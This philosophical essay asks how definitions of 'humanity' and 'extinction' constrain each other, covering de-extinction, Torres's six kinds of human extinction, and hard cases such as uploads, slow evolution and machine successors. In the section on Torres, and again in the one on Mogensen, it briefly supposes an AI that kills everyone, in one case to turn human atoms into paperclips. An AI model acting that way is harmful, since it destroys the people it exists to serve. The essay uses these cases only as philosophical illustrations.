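The bucardo went extinct twice only if the clone was a bucardo, and philosophers of biology disagree about whether an animal produced after a species has vanished can belong to that species. Odenbaugh calls it "resurrection" when the same species returns and "recreation" when scientists or breeders make organisms that closely resemble it but may not belong to it. Selective breeding produces only recreation. The brothers Heinz and Lutz Heck bred cattle for the large bodies and horns and the aggression of the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, whose last known member died in 1627. Their animals look something like aurochs but are still cattle. It is harder to classify an animal cloned from a preserved cell, or an elephant whose genome scientists have edited to match a mammoth's.

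Hull thought that the return of an extinct species was impossible in principle, because he saw a species as a historical entity. If wild turkeys gave rise to birds genetically identical to the dodo, he held, those birds would be a second species because they would not be descended from the original dodos. On the class view, the return of an extinct species would pose no special difficulty.

Slater and Clatterbuck accept that the turkeys are a problem, but not that Hull's view rules out every return from extinction. Hull argued that a species must be continuous in time because there is no reproduction at a distance. They answer that this is true of ordinary reproduction, but that whether cloning can bridge a gap is the point in dispute. They also borrow the philosopher Judith Crane's reply that even if evolution requires continuity, something capable of evolving need not always be continuous,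 just as a car that can run on gasoline need not always have gasoline in it.

Even if a species can have a gap in its existence, the animals before and after the gap must be connected in the right way. Similar traits aren't enough, since a turkey with a dodo's traits would still be a turkey. Slater and Clatterbuck add that it isn't enough for the new traits to depend on the old ones. Engineers could model cold-tolerant elephants on mammoths, but the animals would arguably still be only elephants. Copying the genetic material is a better candidate, because ordinary descent also involves copying. But scientists who work from ancient DNA have to guess at the missing parts, and nobody can say exactly how much guesswork would make the result a different species.

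Critics point out that a cloned mammoth would need an elephant's egg and an elephant mother. Odenbaugh replies that a baby conceived in a laboratory dish is as human as any other, so human help with reproduction doesn't put an animal outside its species. A little foreign DNA doesn't either, since some brown bears on islands in Alaska carry polar bear mitochondria and are still brown bears. These replies seem right about their own cases, but in both cases living parents of the species supply most of the inheritance. A cloned mammoth would have no such parents, and Hull's objection was to the missing generations.

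In *The nature of extinction*, Delord (2007) denies that the extinction of a species is simply like a death, and argues that genetic technology turns species into kinds that "can go extinct and be recreated". In later work that Slater and Clatterbuck discuss, he presents a paradox in which an extinct species cannot return on either of two views of what a species is. If a species is a type of organism that evolution produces, an absence is only a gap between two appearances of the type, so the species never really went extinct and cannot be resurrected. If a species is an ongoing process of reproduction, that process ended for good, and the new animals belong to the process of whichever species bore them.

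The first half of the paradox works only if extinction has to be permanent. Slater and Clatterbuck escape it by accepting that species are types and calling one extinct whenever it has no living members. The type can then be extinct for a time and return. Odenbaugh keeps the permanence requirement and concludes that if a species comes back, we were wrong to think it had gone extinct. He compares this to the black-browed babbler, a bird that nobody had recorded for 170 years until a team found one in Borneo in 2020. The comparison is weak because the babblers were alive all along, whereas a species brought back by cloning had no living members until a laboratory produced one.

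Suppose that no human is alive for a thousand years, and machines then grow a new generation from frozen human cells. On Hull's view, humanity went extinct and the new generation is a copy. On Odenbaugh's view, we never went extinct. On Slater and Clatterbuck's view, we went extinct and came back. The third description seems the clearest because it includes both the thousand years without humans and the people who came after. It assumes that the new generation is human, which is easier to accept for children grown from preserved cells than for creatures that machines designed from old photographs. Slater and Clatterbuck would not expect a single answer for every purpose. We might learn a lot about mammoth physiology from a cloned mammoth but very little about how mammoths behaved, and much the same could be true of people who were not raised by humans.

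### Extinct while individuals live on

All of these definitions of being extinct, except the threshold and functional ones, require that no members be alive. *Extinct and Alive* (2022), a paper in *Philosophia*, proposes another exception. It accepts that losing the last few individuals of a group matters, but argues that other losses also deserve to be called extinction. New technologies can alter a group of organisms so much that it may be appropriate to call the group extinct while its individuals are still alive. The paper suggests that a broader concept of extinction would capture more of what humans are doing to the biosphere.

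Suppose engineers release an edited gene that spreads through a species of wild mouse until every mouse is docile and depends on humans for food. There are as many mice as before, and biologists may still give them the same name, but someone who had valued the wild mice would feel that they were gone. The functional definition doesn't capture this loss, because the mice still breed well.

Such cases show that counting individuals can miss something important, but that doesn't mean we should call the loss extinction. If the word covered both making mice docile and killing them all, we would need a new word for the second, because only the first could be undone by breeding or editing. There is also no obvious point at which alteration becomes extinction. Farmers have been changing animals for thousands of years, and few people would say that each new breed of sheep made an older one extinct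 when the older breed still had living descendants.

The human parallel would be a population that gradually edited out some capacity, such as curiosity or grief, without anyone dying or the number of people changing. If we said that humanity had gone extinct, we would be judging which human traits mattered rather than counting people.

### Torres's six kinds of human extinction

Torres bases a separate type of extinction on a judgment of that sort. In normative extinction, we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that one considers very important. Torres defines it in the Salon essay that introduced terminal and final extinction, and these three types matter most for the dispute about AI. The essay says humanity could undergo at least six types, and the others are demographic, phyletic and premature extinction.

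| Kind | What must be true at the time | What must stay true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | No member of our species is alive | Nothing |
| Phyletic | Our species has changed into another | The old species does not return |
| Terminal | No member of our species is alive | None ever lives again |
| Final | No member of our species is alive, and we have no successors | Neither we nor any successors appear |
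| Normative | We have successors who lack something important | They never gain it, if the loss is to be permanent |
| Premature | Humanity ends before reaching some goal | It never returns to reach it |

Final extinction is a special case of terminal extinction, which is a special case of demographic extinction. If humans died out and were recreated a thousand years later, their extinction would have been demographic but neither terminal nor final. Phyletic extinction can count as terminal because the old species is gone, but it can't be final while our descendants are alive. Normative extinction also requires successors, so final extinction can't occur while they survive.

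Torres illustrates the combinations with an artificial intelligence that kills everyone to use our atoms for paperclips. Our species has then undergone terminal extinction, but not final extinction, because the machine is our successor. It has also undergone normative extinction, for anyone who thinks that a successor should do something better than make paperclips. Torres calls a successor "anything that succeeds or comes after us". This is too broad to take literally, because cockroaches would probably count as successors, and final extinction would then require a nearly lifeless planet. The requirement that we leave no successor makes more sense if a successor has to take our place and owe its existence to us.

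It is also unclear whether we undergo final extinction if our successors later die out. Suppose that machines replace us, run for a thousand years and then stop. We did have successors, so on one reading we never underwent final extinction, although nothing is left of us or of them. Someone who fears an empty universe will want a reading on which final extinction occurs when the last successor is gone. On that reading, final extinction could come centuries after terminal extinction.

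Whether normative extinction has occurred depends on who is judging. Torres describes machines that do science, play music and write poetry but have no conscious experience. Someone who believes that nothing has value without consciousness will think this future no better than final extinction, while someone who values the science and the poems for their own sake may think little has gone wrong. These two people could agree on all the facts about the machines. Torres's wording also doesn't clearly require our species to be dead. The essay mentions posthumans who might keep the remaining humans in pens, like sheep. If those posthumans lacked something important, normative extinction could apparently occur with the humans still alive.

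In Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, Torres discusses premature extinction, in which humanity ends too soon. Judging an extinction premature also requires a standard, namely something humanity should have done first, such as completing a scientific theory of the universe or settling other planets. Someone who thinks humanity has no such task could still regret its extinction, but would have no reason to call it premature.

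The names for these kinds of extinction vary more than the distinctions between them. Torres uses "final extinction" to mean that we die out without successors, but Finkelman reports that Delord uses it for the loss of the information needed to continue a species, and that others use it for the death of every member. "Terminal extinction" varies too. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, the researcher who surveyed philosophers says that most of the survey's questions concern terminal extinction, and uses the term to include the condition that we leave no successors. In the Salon essay, that condition separates final from terminal extinction. If our species died out but left posthuman heirs, it would have undergone terminal extinction in the essay's sense but not in the survey's.

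## Checking that the two definitions fit together

A definition of humanity and a definition of extinction can each be sensible but not work together. Suppose someone defines humanity to include all our successors, because she sees no loss in a change of species, and defines extinction as phyletic extinction, because she wants to allow for slow change. Slow change could then never make humanity extinct, because whatever we turned into would still be humanity. An asteroid that killed everyone wouldn't count as extinction either, because it wouldn't turn us into anything.

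Finneron-Burns says the two concepts are inextricably linked but does not argue for this claim. The argument that follows is not hers, and she might not accept all of it.

### From humanity to extinction

The wider the definition of humanity, the fewer events can count as its extinction. If every successor belongs to humanity, then changing into another species is something that happens to humanity and can't be its end. Terminal and final extinction coincide, because humanity can't die out forever and still have successors. Normative extinction is no longer a kind of extinction, because successors who lacked something important would still belong to humanity, however disappointing they were. Anyone who wanted to call their arrival the end of humanity would have to exclude them from the definition.

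In a footnote, Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species of the genus *Homo*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider humanity extinct in that case, even though *Homo sapiens* would be. She is probably right about the scholars, but part of her reason is that evolution would likely give the new species higher capacities than ours. Natural selection has no general tendency to do that, and fish that live in dark caves, for example, often lose their eyes. Someone who would count our descendants as humanity only if they were highly intelligent is judging by capacities rather than descent.

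Before settling on her own definition, Finneron-Burns discusses one on which humanity consists of human achievements, abilities and flourishing. Under this pure test of capacities, humanity would end if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, even if nobody died. As she points out, it could also continue after the last person died, if machines had the same abilities. Everyone's death would be neither necessary nor sufficient for extinction. The last-member rule could not be applied, since an ability has no last member. "Extinct" would have to mean something like "lost", as it does for languages, which can die out while their last speakers' grandchildren are alive and healthy.

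Her own definition adds human bodies, so the death of everyone once again counts as the end of humanity. But so does the loss of reason, culture or flourishing, which means "extinction" now covers two very different kinds of event. She sometimes separates them by using "human extinction" for the end of the people and speaking of the extinction of humanity when she means something more, and she suggests that Ord might accept the distinction. A careful author can maintain this distinction throughout a paper, but most readers will take the two phrases for synonyms.

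Mogensen expects conservationists to judge who counts as human by likeness to people alive today. This test creates a different difficulty, because likeness comes in degrees. If each generation is slightly less like us than the one before, there is no obvious last member whose death would mark extinction. Either extinction is also a matter of degree, or somebody has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off seems the better option, even though any choice will be arbitrary, because "humanity is 40 percent extinct" is hard to make sense of.

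### From extinction to humanity

The definition of extinction also restricts the definition of humanity. The last-member rule works only if humanity is defined as something that has members, and if we can tell whether any are left. We don't need an exact count. If a thousand computers run copies of one uploaded mind, people may disagree about whether they are a thousand people or one, but the count is above zero either way. The rule doesn't give a clear answer when we can't tell whether anything that remains is a living human. Suppose only one upload is left, paused and stored on a disk. Whether the count is zero depends on whether an upload is human and whether a paused one is alive, and the last-member rule doesn't settle either question.

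Finneron-Burns raises a seemingly similar difficulty about numbers. She asks how many humans it takes to constitute humanity, as in the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Because she finds no clear answer, she concludes that "human beings collectively" is not a very useful definition. But under the last-member rule, the answer is one, since a single living human is enough to keep humanity from being extinct. The number is unclear only if humanity is a group with a minimum size, like her forest. The puzzle therefore comes from combining a definition based on members with an idea of extinction that suits groups.

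A minimum population size makes sense as a threshold for extinction only under some definitions of humanity. Estimates of the smallest viable human population depend on the need for genetic diversity. Uploads have no genes, and one upload could fill a planet by copying itself. If a definition of humanity includes uploads, and a population counts as extinct once it is too small to recover, then uploads need a different test, perhaps one based on working computers and power.

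The requirement that extinction be permanent has the largest consequences, because we can't say that humanity has gone forever without knowing what would count as its return. The two main views of what a species is differ on this.

If humanity is a class that includes anything with the right traits, it returns whenever such beings appear. Terminal extinction then requires that none ever appear again, on any planet and from any cause. Nobody could check this, and in a large enough universe it may well be false. If humanity is instead a historical lineage, identical humanoids on a distant planet would not belong to it. Once the last human has died and no frozen cells, embryos or genetic records remain, nothing could restart the lineage, so its extinction is almost automatically permanent.

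So anyone who holds the class view has a good reason to drop the requirement that extinction be permanent, as Slater and Clatterbuck do, but those who hold the lineage view can keep it without giving up much.

### Trading a wider "humanity" for a stricter "extinction"

Torres describes one outlook in two ways. The first is that many people in the circles Torres criticizes define humanity as *Homo sapiens* plus any successors that are conscious, have a certain moral status and so on. The second is that the same people care about avoiding final and normative extinction but not terminal extinction. The first description widens "humanity" to include successors, while the second keeps the word for the species and accounts for successors by distinguishing kinds of extinction.

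Simple algebra shows that the two descriptions usually agree. Let N be the number of living members of *Homo sapiens*, S the number of successors, and G the number of successors who have the required qualities.

- With the wider "humanity", extinction occurs when N + G = 0.
- With the narrower "humanity", the outcome to avoid occurs when N = 0 and either S = 0 (final extinction) or S is above zero but G = 0 (normative extinction).

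If there are no successors, there are no good ones, so G = 0 in both branches of the second condition. Numbers of people can't be negative, so the first condition also requires N and G to be zero, which makes the two conditions equivalent.

The trade between the two definitions is simpler if successors need no special qualities. If a plague kills everyone and nothing takes our place, then "final extinction of *Homo sapiens*" and "terminal extinction of humanity, successors included" are both true, and if uploads replace us and thrive, both are false. We therefore can't tell which definition a speaker holds just from whether they judge that humanity has ended.

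The match fails if successors replace us and then die out a million years later. Humanity, defined to include those successors, undergoes terminal extinction when the last of them dies. *Homo sapiens* also undergoes final extinction if the term requires only that no successors remain, but not if it requires that we never left any.

| What happens | Final extinction of *Homo sapiens*, if we must never have left successors | Final extinction of *Homo sapiens*, if no successors may remain | Terminal extinction of humanity, successors included |
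|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successors replace us and never die out | No | No | No |
| Successors replace us and die out a million years later | Never | After a million years | After a million years |
| Successors replace us, then build very different machines that replace them | No | Unclear | No, if successors of successors count |

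The last row involves a chain of successors. Ord counts as part of humanity any new moral agents to whom "we" give rise. Once those agents belong to humanity, "we" presumably includes them, so any moral agents they create belong to humanity too, and so on without limit. The later machines would less clearly be successors of *Homo sapiens*, because they would replace other machines and might have no memory of us. Someone who wants humanity to last may not have realized that the wider definition commits her to the whole chain.

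The two definitions can also fail to fit together while people are alive. Normative extinction, as Torres words it, may not require our species to have died out, but under the wider definition of humanity, no kind of extinction has happened as long as N is above zero.

Asking about something other than extinction can help show which definition someone holds. If eight billion biological humans and two billion uploads live side by side, how large is humanity? If a government deletes a million uploads, has it killed a million human beings? Someone who has widened "humanity" to include uploads has to answer ten billion and yes, while someone who has only made "extinct" stricter can answer eight billion and no.

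The stricter definition of "extinct" also has a drawback, since we normally call a kind extinct if it once existed and will never exist again. Someone who says that *Homo sapiens* has gone forever but is not extinct needs a third category between living and extinct, and will confuse people who use the word in its normal sense. The wider definition of "humanity" avoids this problem, but people who use it have to call the machines human.

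The choice of definition also affects how we label people's views. Torres notes that some views are pro-extinctionist (they favor our extinction) on a narrow definition of humanity but not on a broad one. In the Truthdig essay *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres accuses people who claim to care deeply about avoiding human extinction of being just as set on eliminating our species as those who openly want it gone. On the broad definition, their claim to oppose extinction may be sincere. Even on the narrow one, the accusation is too strong for someone who would merely be content to see our species fade away among its successors.

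### Two ways for a pair to go wrong

A pair of definitions can count one condition twice. Suppose someone accepts Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, which requires flourishing, and also accepts normative extinction, with flourishing as the quality that successors ought to have. If a tyranny then makes every life on Earth permanently wretched, humanity has ended because nobody flourishes. But the wretched people come after humanity and lack flourishing, so they seem to be inadequate successors, and normative extinction has occurred as well. The odd result is that these people are their own successors and a single loss of flourishing counts as two extinctions.

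This matters mainly if she is adding up risks rather than answering yes or no. If she puts the chance of such a tyranny at 5 percent and lists it as both the end of humanity and normative extinction, she may count it twice and report a total risk of 10 percent. The two requirements might also set different standards, so that a fairly miserable population would flourish enough to meet one but not the other.

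The remedy is to require flourishing in only one place. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk, quoted in Torres's essay on defining such risks, does roughly this. One clause covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life, and another covers outcomes that permanently and drastically limit its potential. A wretched but intelligent population would fall only under the second clause. The separation isn't perfect, because a permanent loss of intelligence could fall under both.

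The other fault is that the definitions can imply that humanity ends and begins again repeatedly. This happens when the definition of humanity requires flourishing and the definition of extinction requires only that humanity doesn't exist at the moment. If twenty worldwide famines in a thousand years each make everyone wretched for a few years, humanity goes extinct twenty times under these definitions, even if the population never falls below a hundred million.

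Neither definition alone implies that humanity ends with each famine. Someone could avoid this result by keeping the flourishing requirement and adding that extinction must be permanent, or by keeping the looser sense of extinction and defining humanity as *Homo sapiens*.

The requirement that extinction be permanent is harder to check under some definitions of humanity than under others. It is easy to check if humanity means the species, because a population of zero normally stays at zero. If humanity is defined by its flourishing, nobody could confirm that it had ended forever, because misery has no comparable tendency to last.

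### When the dependence can be ignored

Mogensen compares futures that share our past but differ in whether humans go extinct by a certain date. He observes that the nearer that date is, the less likely hard cases are, and the more likely it is that the extinction of humanity, on any more concrete definition, coincides with the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. A species takes a long time to evolve into another, and nobody has yet uploaded a human mind, so if everyone died tomorrow, there would be no posthumans who might count as part of humanity.

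He also gives reasons to choose a near date. We have more control over our survival in the near term, and the present may be unusually dangerous. Ord calls the current level of risk unsustainable and expects it to last no more than a few centuries. Choosing a near date still lets us consider the distant future, because asking how well things would go if we survived until 2100 doesn't assume that we would die out in 2101.

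The definitions matter more for questions without a time limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes avoiding extinction during a specified period from avoiding it eventually. Any of the usual definitions will often do for asking whether humanity will survive the next ten years, but someone who asks whether it will ever go extinct has to decide whether descendants a million years from now would count as humanity.

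Mogensen's point needs two qualifications that he doesn't discuss. First, a case is hard because successors are present, and its date is only a rough guide to whether they are. Second, if the move to digital life begins within our lifetimes, as Torres says many people hope, the hard cases are only decades away. In 2018, Sam Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with a company to have their brains preserved.

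Whether the definitions agree therefore depends on the cause of extinction as well as the date. Mogensen reports that Ord attributes a fifth of this century's total existential risk to engineered pandemics. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no successors, so almost any pair of definitions would give the same answer. But if an artificial intelligence killed everyone next year and continued to exist, Torres would count it as a successor, and the definitions would give different answers despite the near date.

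The other qualification applies to definitions that require the group to meet some condition. An early date makes successors less likely, but human culture could still collapse or misery spread. A nuclear war this year could leave a small, scattered population with no prospect of recovery. Humanity would then already have ended under Finneron-Burns's definition, even though *Homo sapiens* had survived.

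Some people's ethical views let them ignore the dependence when judging how bad our extinction would be. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Torres, who holds such a view, points out that its supporters can say everything they want to about its badness without mentioning extinction. They still need the two definitions to say whether humanity has ended.

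Critch and Krueger suggest another way to avoid the problem. They set aside the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them kept running. They think people might agree more easily on which scenarios count as extinction than on what benefits humanity, or at least agree to avoid all such scenarios. A group that decides to prevent every outcome any of its members would call extinction doesn't need to agree on a definition. This works if no member wants any of the disputed outcomes, but it fails for a group that includes someone like Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines replacing us.

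### Whether only "humanity" needs defining

One might object that this discussion overcomplicates the word "extinction". On this view, extinction means the end of the last member, for humans as for dodos, and people disagree only about who counts as a member.

Ordinary usage supports the objection. The EA Forum defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. *Extinct and Alive* proposes a broader concept but acknowledges that people usually associate extinction with the death of the last individual.

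We seem not to need a stricter definition of "extinction" if we can use a wider definition of "humanity" instead. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. If final extinction requires that no successors remain, it is the permanent end of the last member of a larger group that includes our successors. If normative extinction requires our species to be dead, avoiding both final and normative extinction means preserving a group that includes our species and only those successors who are good enough. The three terms then describe the end of different groups, so one meaning of "extinct" is enough for all of them.

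The objection succeeds for most of the dispute about uploads and machines. Two people who disagree about whether the uploads prevent our extinction could agree to call a group "extinct" when its last member is gone, and argue only about which group they want to survive. They would probably understand each other better if they did.

The dodo rule fails when a group must meet some condition to count as humanity. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity can end because culture disappears, even if billions of people are still alive. A defender of the objection could reply that humanity is a single thing, and that it goes extinct when the number of such things falls from one to zero. But then we would no longer be counting people, and we would need a way to determine when a group stops being humanity, which the dodo rule doesn't provide.

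People who agree completely about who is human can still disagree about whether extinction must be permanent. If machines grew new humans from frozen cells after three centuries with nobody alive, two people could agree that both populations were human but disagree about whether humanity had been extinct in between. No definition of humanity could settle this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for such differences in its mathematics, where biological extinction depends on the endpoint and the "temporal criteria adopted in an assessment".

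Thresholds are weaker evidence against the objection, because someone defending it can keep the last-member rule and treat losing the ability to recover as a stage of going extinct.

The objection therefore shows that "extinction" needs less defining than Torres's six kinds might suggest. We still have to decide whether extinction must be permanent and, if humanity is more than a collection of members, what it would mean for humanity to end.

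### Whether the dependence is a vicious circle

If the definitions of humanity and extinction depend on each other, it may seem that we can't define either term, because we would need to define the other one first.

If we defined humanity as the thing whose end is human extinction, and human extinction as the end of humanity, the definitions would be viciously circular. They would rule nothing out, so even the Roman Empire would satisfy them if we called its end "human extinction".

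The definitions people actually propose don't have this fault, because "humanity" and "extinction" each have some meaning independent of the other. We can explain what it means for the dodo to be extinct without mentioning humans, and what a human body or reasoning is without mentioning extinction.

Finneron-Burns recommends her definition of humanity partly because it gives a plausible account of which scenarios would count as extinction. This does not make the definition circular, because the judgments about extinction are evidence for it and not part of it. Linguists similarly use native speakers' judgments about sentences as evidence for a grammar, and can revise the grammar or, occasionally, set aside a judgment. Philosophers call this back-and-forth adjustment reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls.

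The two definitions depend on each other like x and y in the equation x + y = 10. Choosing one number fixes the other. This isn't circular, but the equation has many solutions, and we need further information to choose among them. Similarly, checking that the definitions fit together can rule out a pair without showing which of the remaining pairs to use. If Mogensen is right, our reasons for caring about survival provide much of the missing information.

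It also doesn't matter much which word we define first. Someone who is sure she cares about human beings with bodies can start with "humanity" and then ask what it would take for them to be gone. Someone who mainly fears a universe with nobody in it can start by requiring that extinction leave no successors, and then notice that this has the same effect as counting successors as part of humanity. Either of them may have to revise her first definition after settling the second.

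This freedom to revise the definitions makes it easy to cheat. Someone who hopes to upload his mind can widen "humanity" or make "extinct" stricter until a world of uploads counts as one where humanity survives, and the two definitions may still fit together perfectly. To test whether he really accepts them, we should apply the same definitions to a case where he dislikes the result, such as one where the only surviving uploads are the fanatics who killed everyone else.

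## Testing a pair of definitions on hard cases

Under nearly all definitions, humanity has ended if a plague kills everyone and leaves nothing behind, so that case can't help anyone choose between them. Harder cases can help, because they separate things that the plague destroys together, such as living bodies, the ability to reason and any chance of a return. Someone who tests her definitions on several such cases may find that they imply verdicts she didn't expect.

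### Four pairs and eight cases

Two of the pairs define humanity as *Homo sapiens*. The terminal pair counts humanity as extinct when no member of the species is alive and none ever will be again. The final pair also requires that no successors remain. Ord's pair uses his definition of humanity, which includes any new moral agents we give rise to, and counts humanity as extinct when its last member is gone for good. Finneron-Burns's pair counts humanity as having ended when human bodies, reason, culture or flourishing disappears.

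Finneron-Burns devised the first three cases below. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) describes the case of the disconnected generations. The rest are cases from earlier chapters, with enough detail added to allow a verdict.

- Last Man Standing: a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population.
- Stupid Virus: a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason but leaves their bodies healthy.
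- Hell on Earth: everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.
- Disconnected generations: people continue to exist, but each generation starts from nothing and doesn't know that earlier ones existed.
- Slow evolution: over a few million years our descendants become a new species, at least as capable as we are.
- Universal uploading: everyone becomes a successful upload, and no biological human ever lives again.
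- Artificial successors: conscious machines that are moral agents, but not copies of any human mind, take our place, and no human ever lives again.
- Revival: everyone dies, and 1,000 years later machines grow a new generation from frozen embryos.

The table shows whether humanity is extinct in each case.

| Case | Terminal pair | Final pair | Ord's pair | Finneron-Burns's pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
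| Last Man Standing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stupid Virus | No | No | Depends on why humans count as members | Yes |
| Hell on Earth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Disconnected generations | No | No | No | Depends on what culture is |
| Slow evolution | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Universal uploading | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Artificial successors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Revival | No | No | No | Yes, for 1,000 years |

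No case here counts as extinction on the final pair, because in every case somebody survives, replaces us or comes back. Three of the columns also follow a pattern, and a row that broke it would contain an error. Any case that counts as extinction on the final pair must also count on the terminal pair, which requires less, and therefore on Finneron-Burns's, because there are no human bodies without *Homo sapiens*.

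### Survivors who cannot recover

Finneron-Burns uses Last Man Standing to argue against the view that humanity is simply all living humans. She grants that humans aren't extinct while the couple are alive, but thinks that humanity is over. She doubts that people who work on existential risk would be reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived.

According to Torres, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the death of 100 percent of humanity would be far worse than the death of 99 percent, because losing the last percent also means losing all future goods and value. The couple in Last Man Standing are part of that last percent. They are still alive, but humanity will not recover, so nearly everything Parfit feared losing is already lost.

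Mogensen considers an argument that extinction at any particular time is never a great tragedy. If a catastrophe kills everyone on a certain day, the most similar history in which humanity survives that day is one where the same catastrophe takes slightly longer. That history would be little better and possibly worse. He compares this to a young woman killed by a bus who might otherwise have lived for a few weeks with terrible injuries. Last Man Standing is a history of this kind. People who want to prevent extinction want humanity to have a long future, which merely postponing the last death doesn't achieve.

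This explains why the couple's survival is little comfort, but it doesn't show that humanity has already ended. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended because such a small population is unlikely to flourish or continue scientific or cultural progress. But her definition requires culture, not progress, and two people who talk, sing and teach their children have some culture. They might also be happy, as she allows in her remark about happy survivors.

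A claim by Ernest Partridge would help her. According to *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella, 2026), an essay on Torres's history of the idea of extinction, Partridge argued that people need to value something that will outlast them, and that knowing extinction was certain would make their lives feel empty. If so, the couple probably wouldn't flourish. But the same would be true of eight billion people who learned that an unstoppable asteroid would hit the Earth in thirty years. If despair were enough to end flourishing, humanity would end when astronomers announced the asteroid, thirty years before it hit.

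### How many humans make humanity

We can set out Finneron-Burns's heap puzzle about the number of humans as an argument:

1. Eight billion people make up humanity.
2. If a group of people makes up humanity, it still does after losing one person, as long as somebody is left.
3. Therefore, a single person makes up humanity.

The conclusion follows if we apply the second step repeatedly. Someone who accepts the last-member rule can accept this conclusion. But someone who denies that one person can be humanity has to reject the second step, and that seems to imply that at some population size, say 5,112, a single death ends humanity.

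Some philosophers respond to puzzles like this by saying that there is an exact boundary but we can't know where it is. Others say that a vague statement is true if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. On this second view, "humanity still exists" is true of eight billion people and false of an empty planet, but may be neither true nor false of the couple. This fits the mixed reactions to Last Man Standing fairly well.

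A definition can be vague and still be useful. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet we can usually tell who is.

Finneron-Burns's own definition also has more vague boundaries than the one she rejects. Suppose the Stupid Virus misses one village of four hundred people, who go on reasoning, making music and living well. It is unclear whether humanity has shrunk to that village or has ended because four hundred people are too few. We could ask the same question about a single happy village in Hell on Earth, and also how happy it would have to be.

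### Bodies without reason

Finneron-Burns gives several versions of the Stupid Virus. In one, people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. In two others, which she borrows from Bostrom, civilization collapses and never regains what it had, or people evolve to be very numerous but unintelligent. In the version with an actual virus, she says, people could no longer use complex language or produce art and science, and would not really differ from other animals.

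She finds support in a group of people Parfit describes, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about science, the arts and moral progress. She argues that such people should not prefer the Stupid Virus to extinction, because what matters to them is lost in both cases. She is right, but two events can be equally bad without being the same event, just as a family can lose its home either to fraud or to a fire that destroys the house.

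Mantella cites the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes* as an example of *Homo sapiens* surviving while "humanity" dies or gets lost. He adds that if climate change keeps getting worse, people in a much nearer future may live in ways we wouldn't recognize as fully human, even if an anthropologist would recognize their skeletons as human.

The final pair and Ord's pair agree on every other row of the table, including uploads, but they may disagree about the virus. On the final pair, humanity is not extinct, because billions of members of *Homo sapiens* are alive and their ability to reason is irrelevant. On Ord's pair, the answer depends on why humans belong to humanity. If being human is enough, they still belong after the virus, but if they belong because they respond to moral reasons, the virus leaves humanity with no members.

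Ord's wording doesn't settle whether humanity would survive a virus that destroyed our ability to respond to moral reasons. He includes any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to, which may suggest that humans belong because they are moral agents too. He also explains that he is interested in humanity because we can respond to moral reasons. But if every member had to be a moral agent, babies wouldn't belong to humanity even now. He could avoid this by including anyone who will normally grow into a moral agent. Humanity would then survive if the virus harmed only people now alive, since their children could still become moral agents, but it would be extinct if the damage were hereditary.

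The apes in the film, who talk, argue and keep mute humans in cages, make the difference between the pairs easier to see. Suppose human scientists had bred them for intelligence. If only moral agents can be members of humanity, then on Ord's pair humanity would now consist of the apes and not the people in the cages. On the final pair, humanity isn't extinct because the people in the cages are still alive, whatever the apes are like.

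(Uploads don't separate the two pairs, because a successful upload is both a successor and a moral agent.)

### Generations that start from nothing

Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that more happy lives are better, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. His disconnected generations could contain as many happy lives as any other future. Someone who cares only about that number therefore has nothing to regret, but someone who values humanity for its own sake may feel that much of what she valued is gone.

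On the pairs other than Finneron-Burns's, humanity clearly survives, since there are always people who can reason morally. She suspects that what the disconnected generations lack is a connection to past and future people, but she doesn't apply her final definition to them. They have human bodies and can reason, and they may flourish. Whether they have culture is less clear. They could invent songs, laws and even a simple science within one lifetime, but if culture is what one generation hands down to the next, they have none.

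Mantella describes the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that extinction would be like a second death for people who had already died, because everyone would forget them forever and their efforts would be in vain. In the disconnected generations, everyone suffers this second death as soon as their own generation is gone, although the species never dies out. Someone who shares Anders's fear has reason to find this future about as bad as extinction, but that doesn't make it extinction. If each generation did create a culture of its own, calling this future extinction would oddly imply that humanity begins and ends once in every lifetime.

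### Descendants, uploads and machines

Under the terminal pair, slow evolution ends humanity, but nobody can say exactly when. Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* explains that, in one sense, a species is extinct when its living descendants no longer show the diagnostic traits taxonomists used to describe it. How many traits the descendants must lose is largely arbitrary, so this is another heap problem, this time over generations.

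Finneron-Burns's pair of definitions gives the same verdict, since she excludes everything outside our species. Her reason is the kinship we feel with our own kind, but that only weakly supports the exclusion here, because every parent in the series feels kinship with her children. She could fix this by counting as human anything whose body descends from ours. That would change her verdict on slow evolution but not on uploads or machines.

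Finneron-Burns disagrees most clearly with Bostrom and Ord about uploading. They would say that humanity continues, while she thinks it has ended. She doesn't claim that uploads would be worse off than us, and thinks they might live longer, feel no physical pain and have more time for "robot games and leisure". They would also have reason and culture, so her verdict depends entirely on their lack of human bodies.

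She presses her opponents to accept a further conclusion. *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out eventually, so if what matters is that science, art and flourishing continue, perhaps we should put less effort into delaying our extinction and more into having successors ready before it happens. Bostrom and Ord could reply that they have good reason to do both, because a species that dies out too soon leaves no successors.

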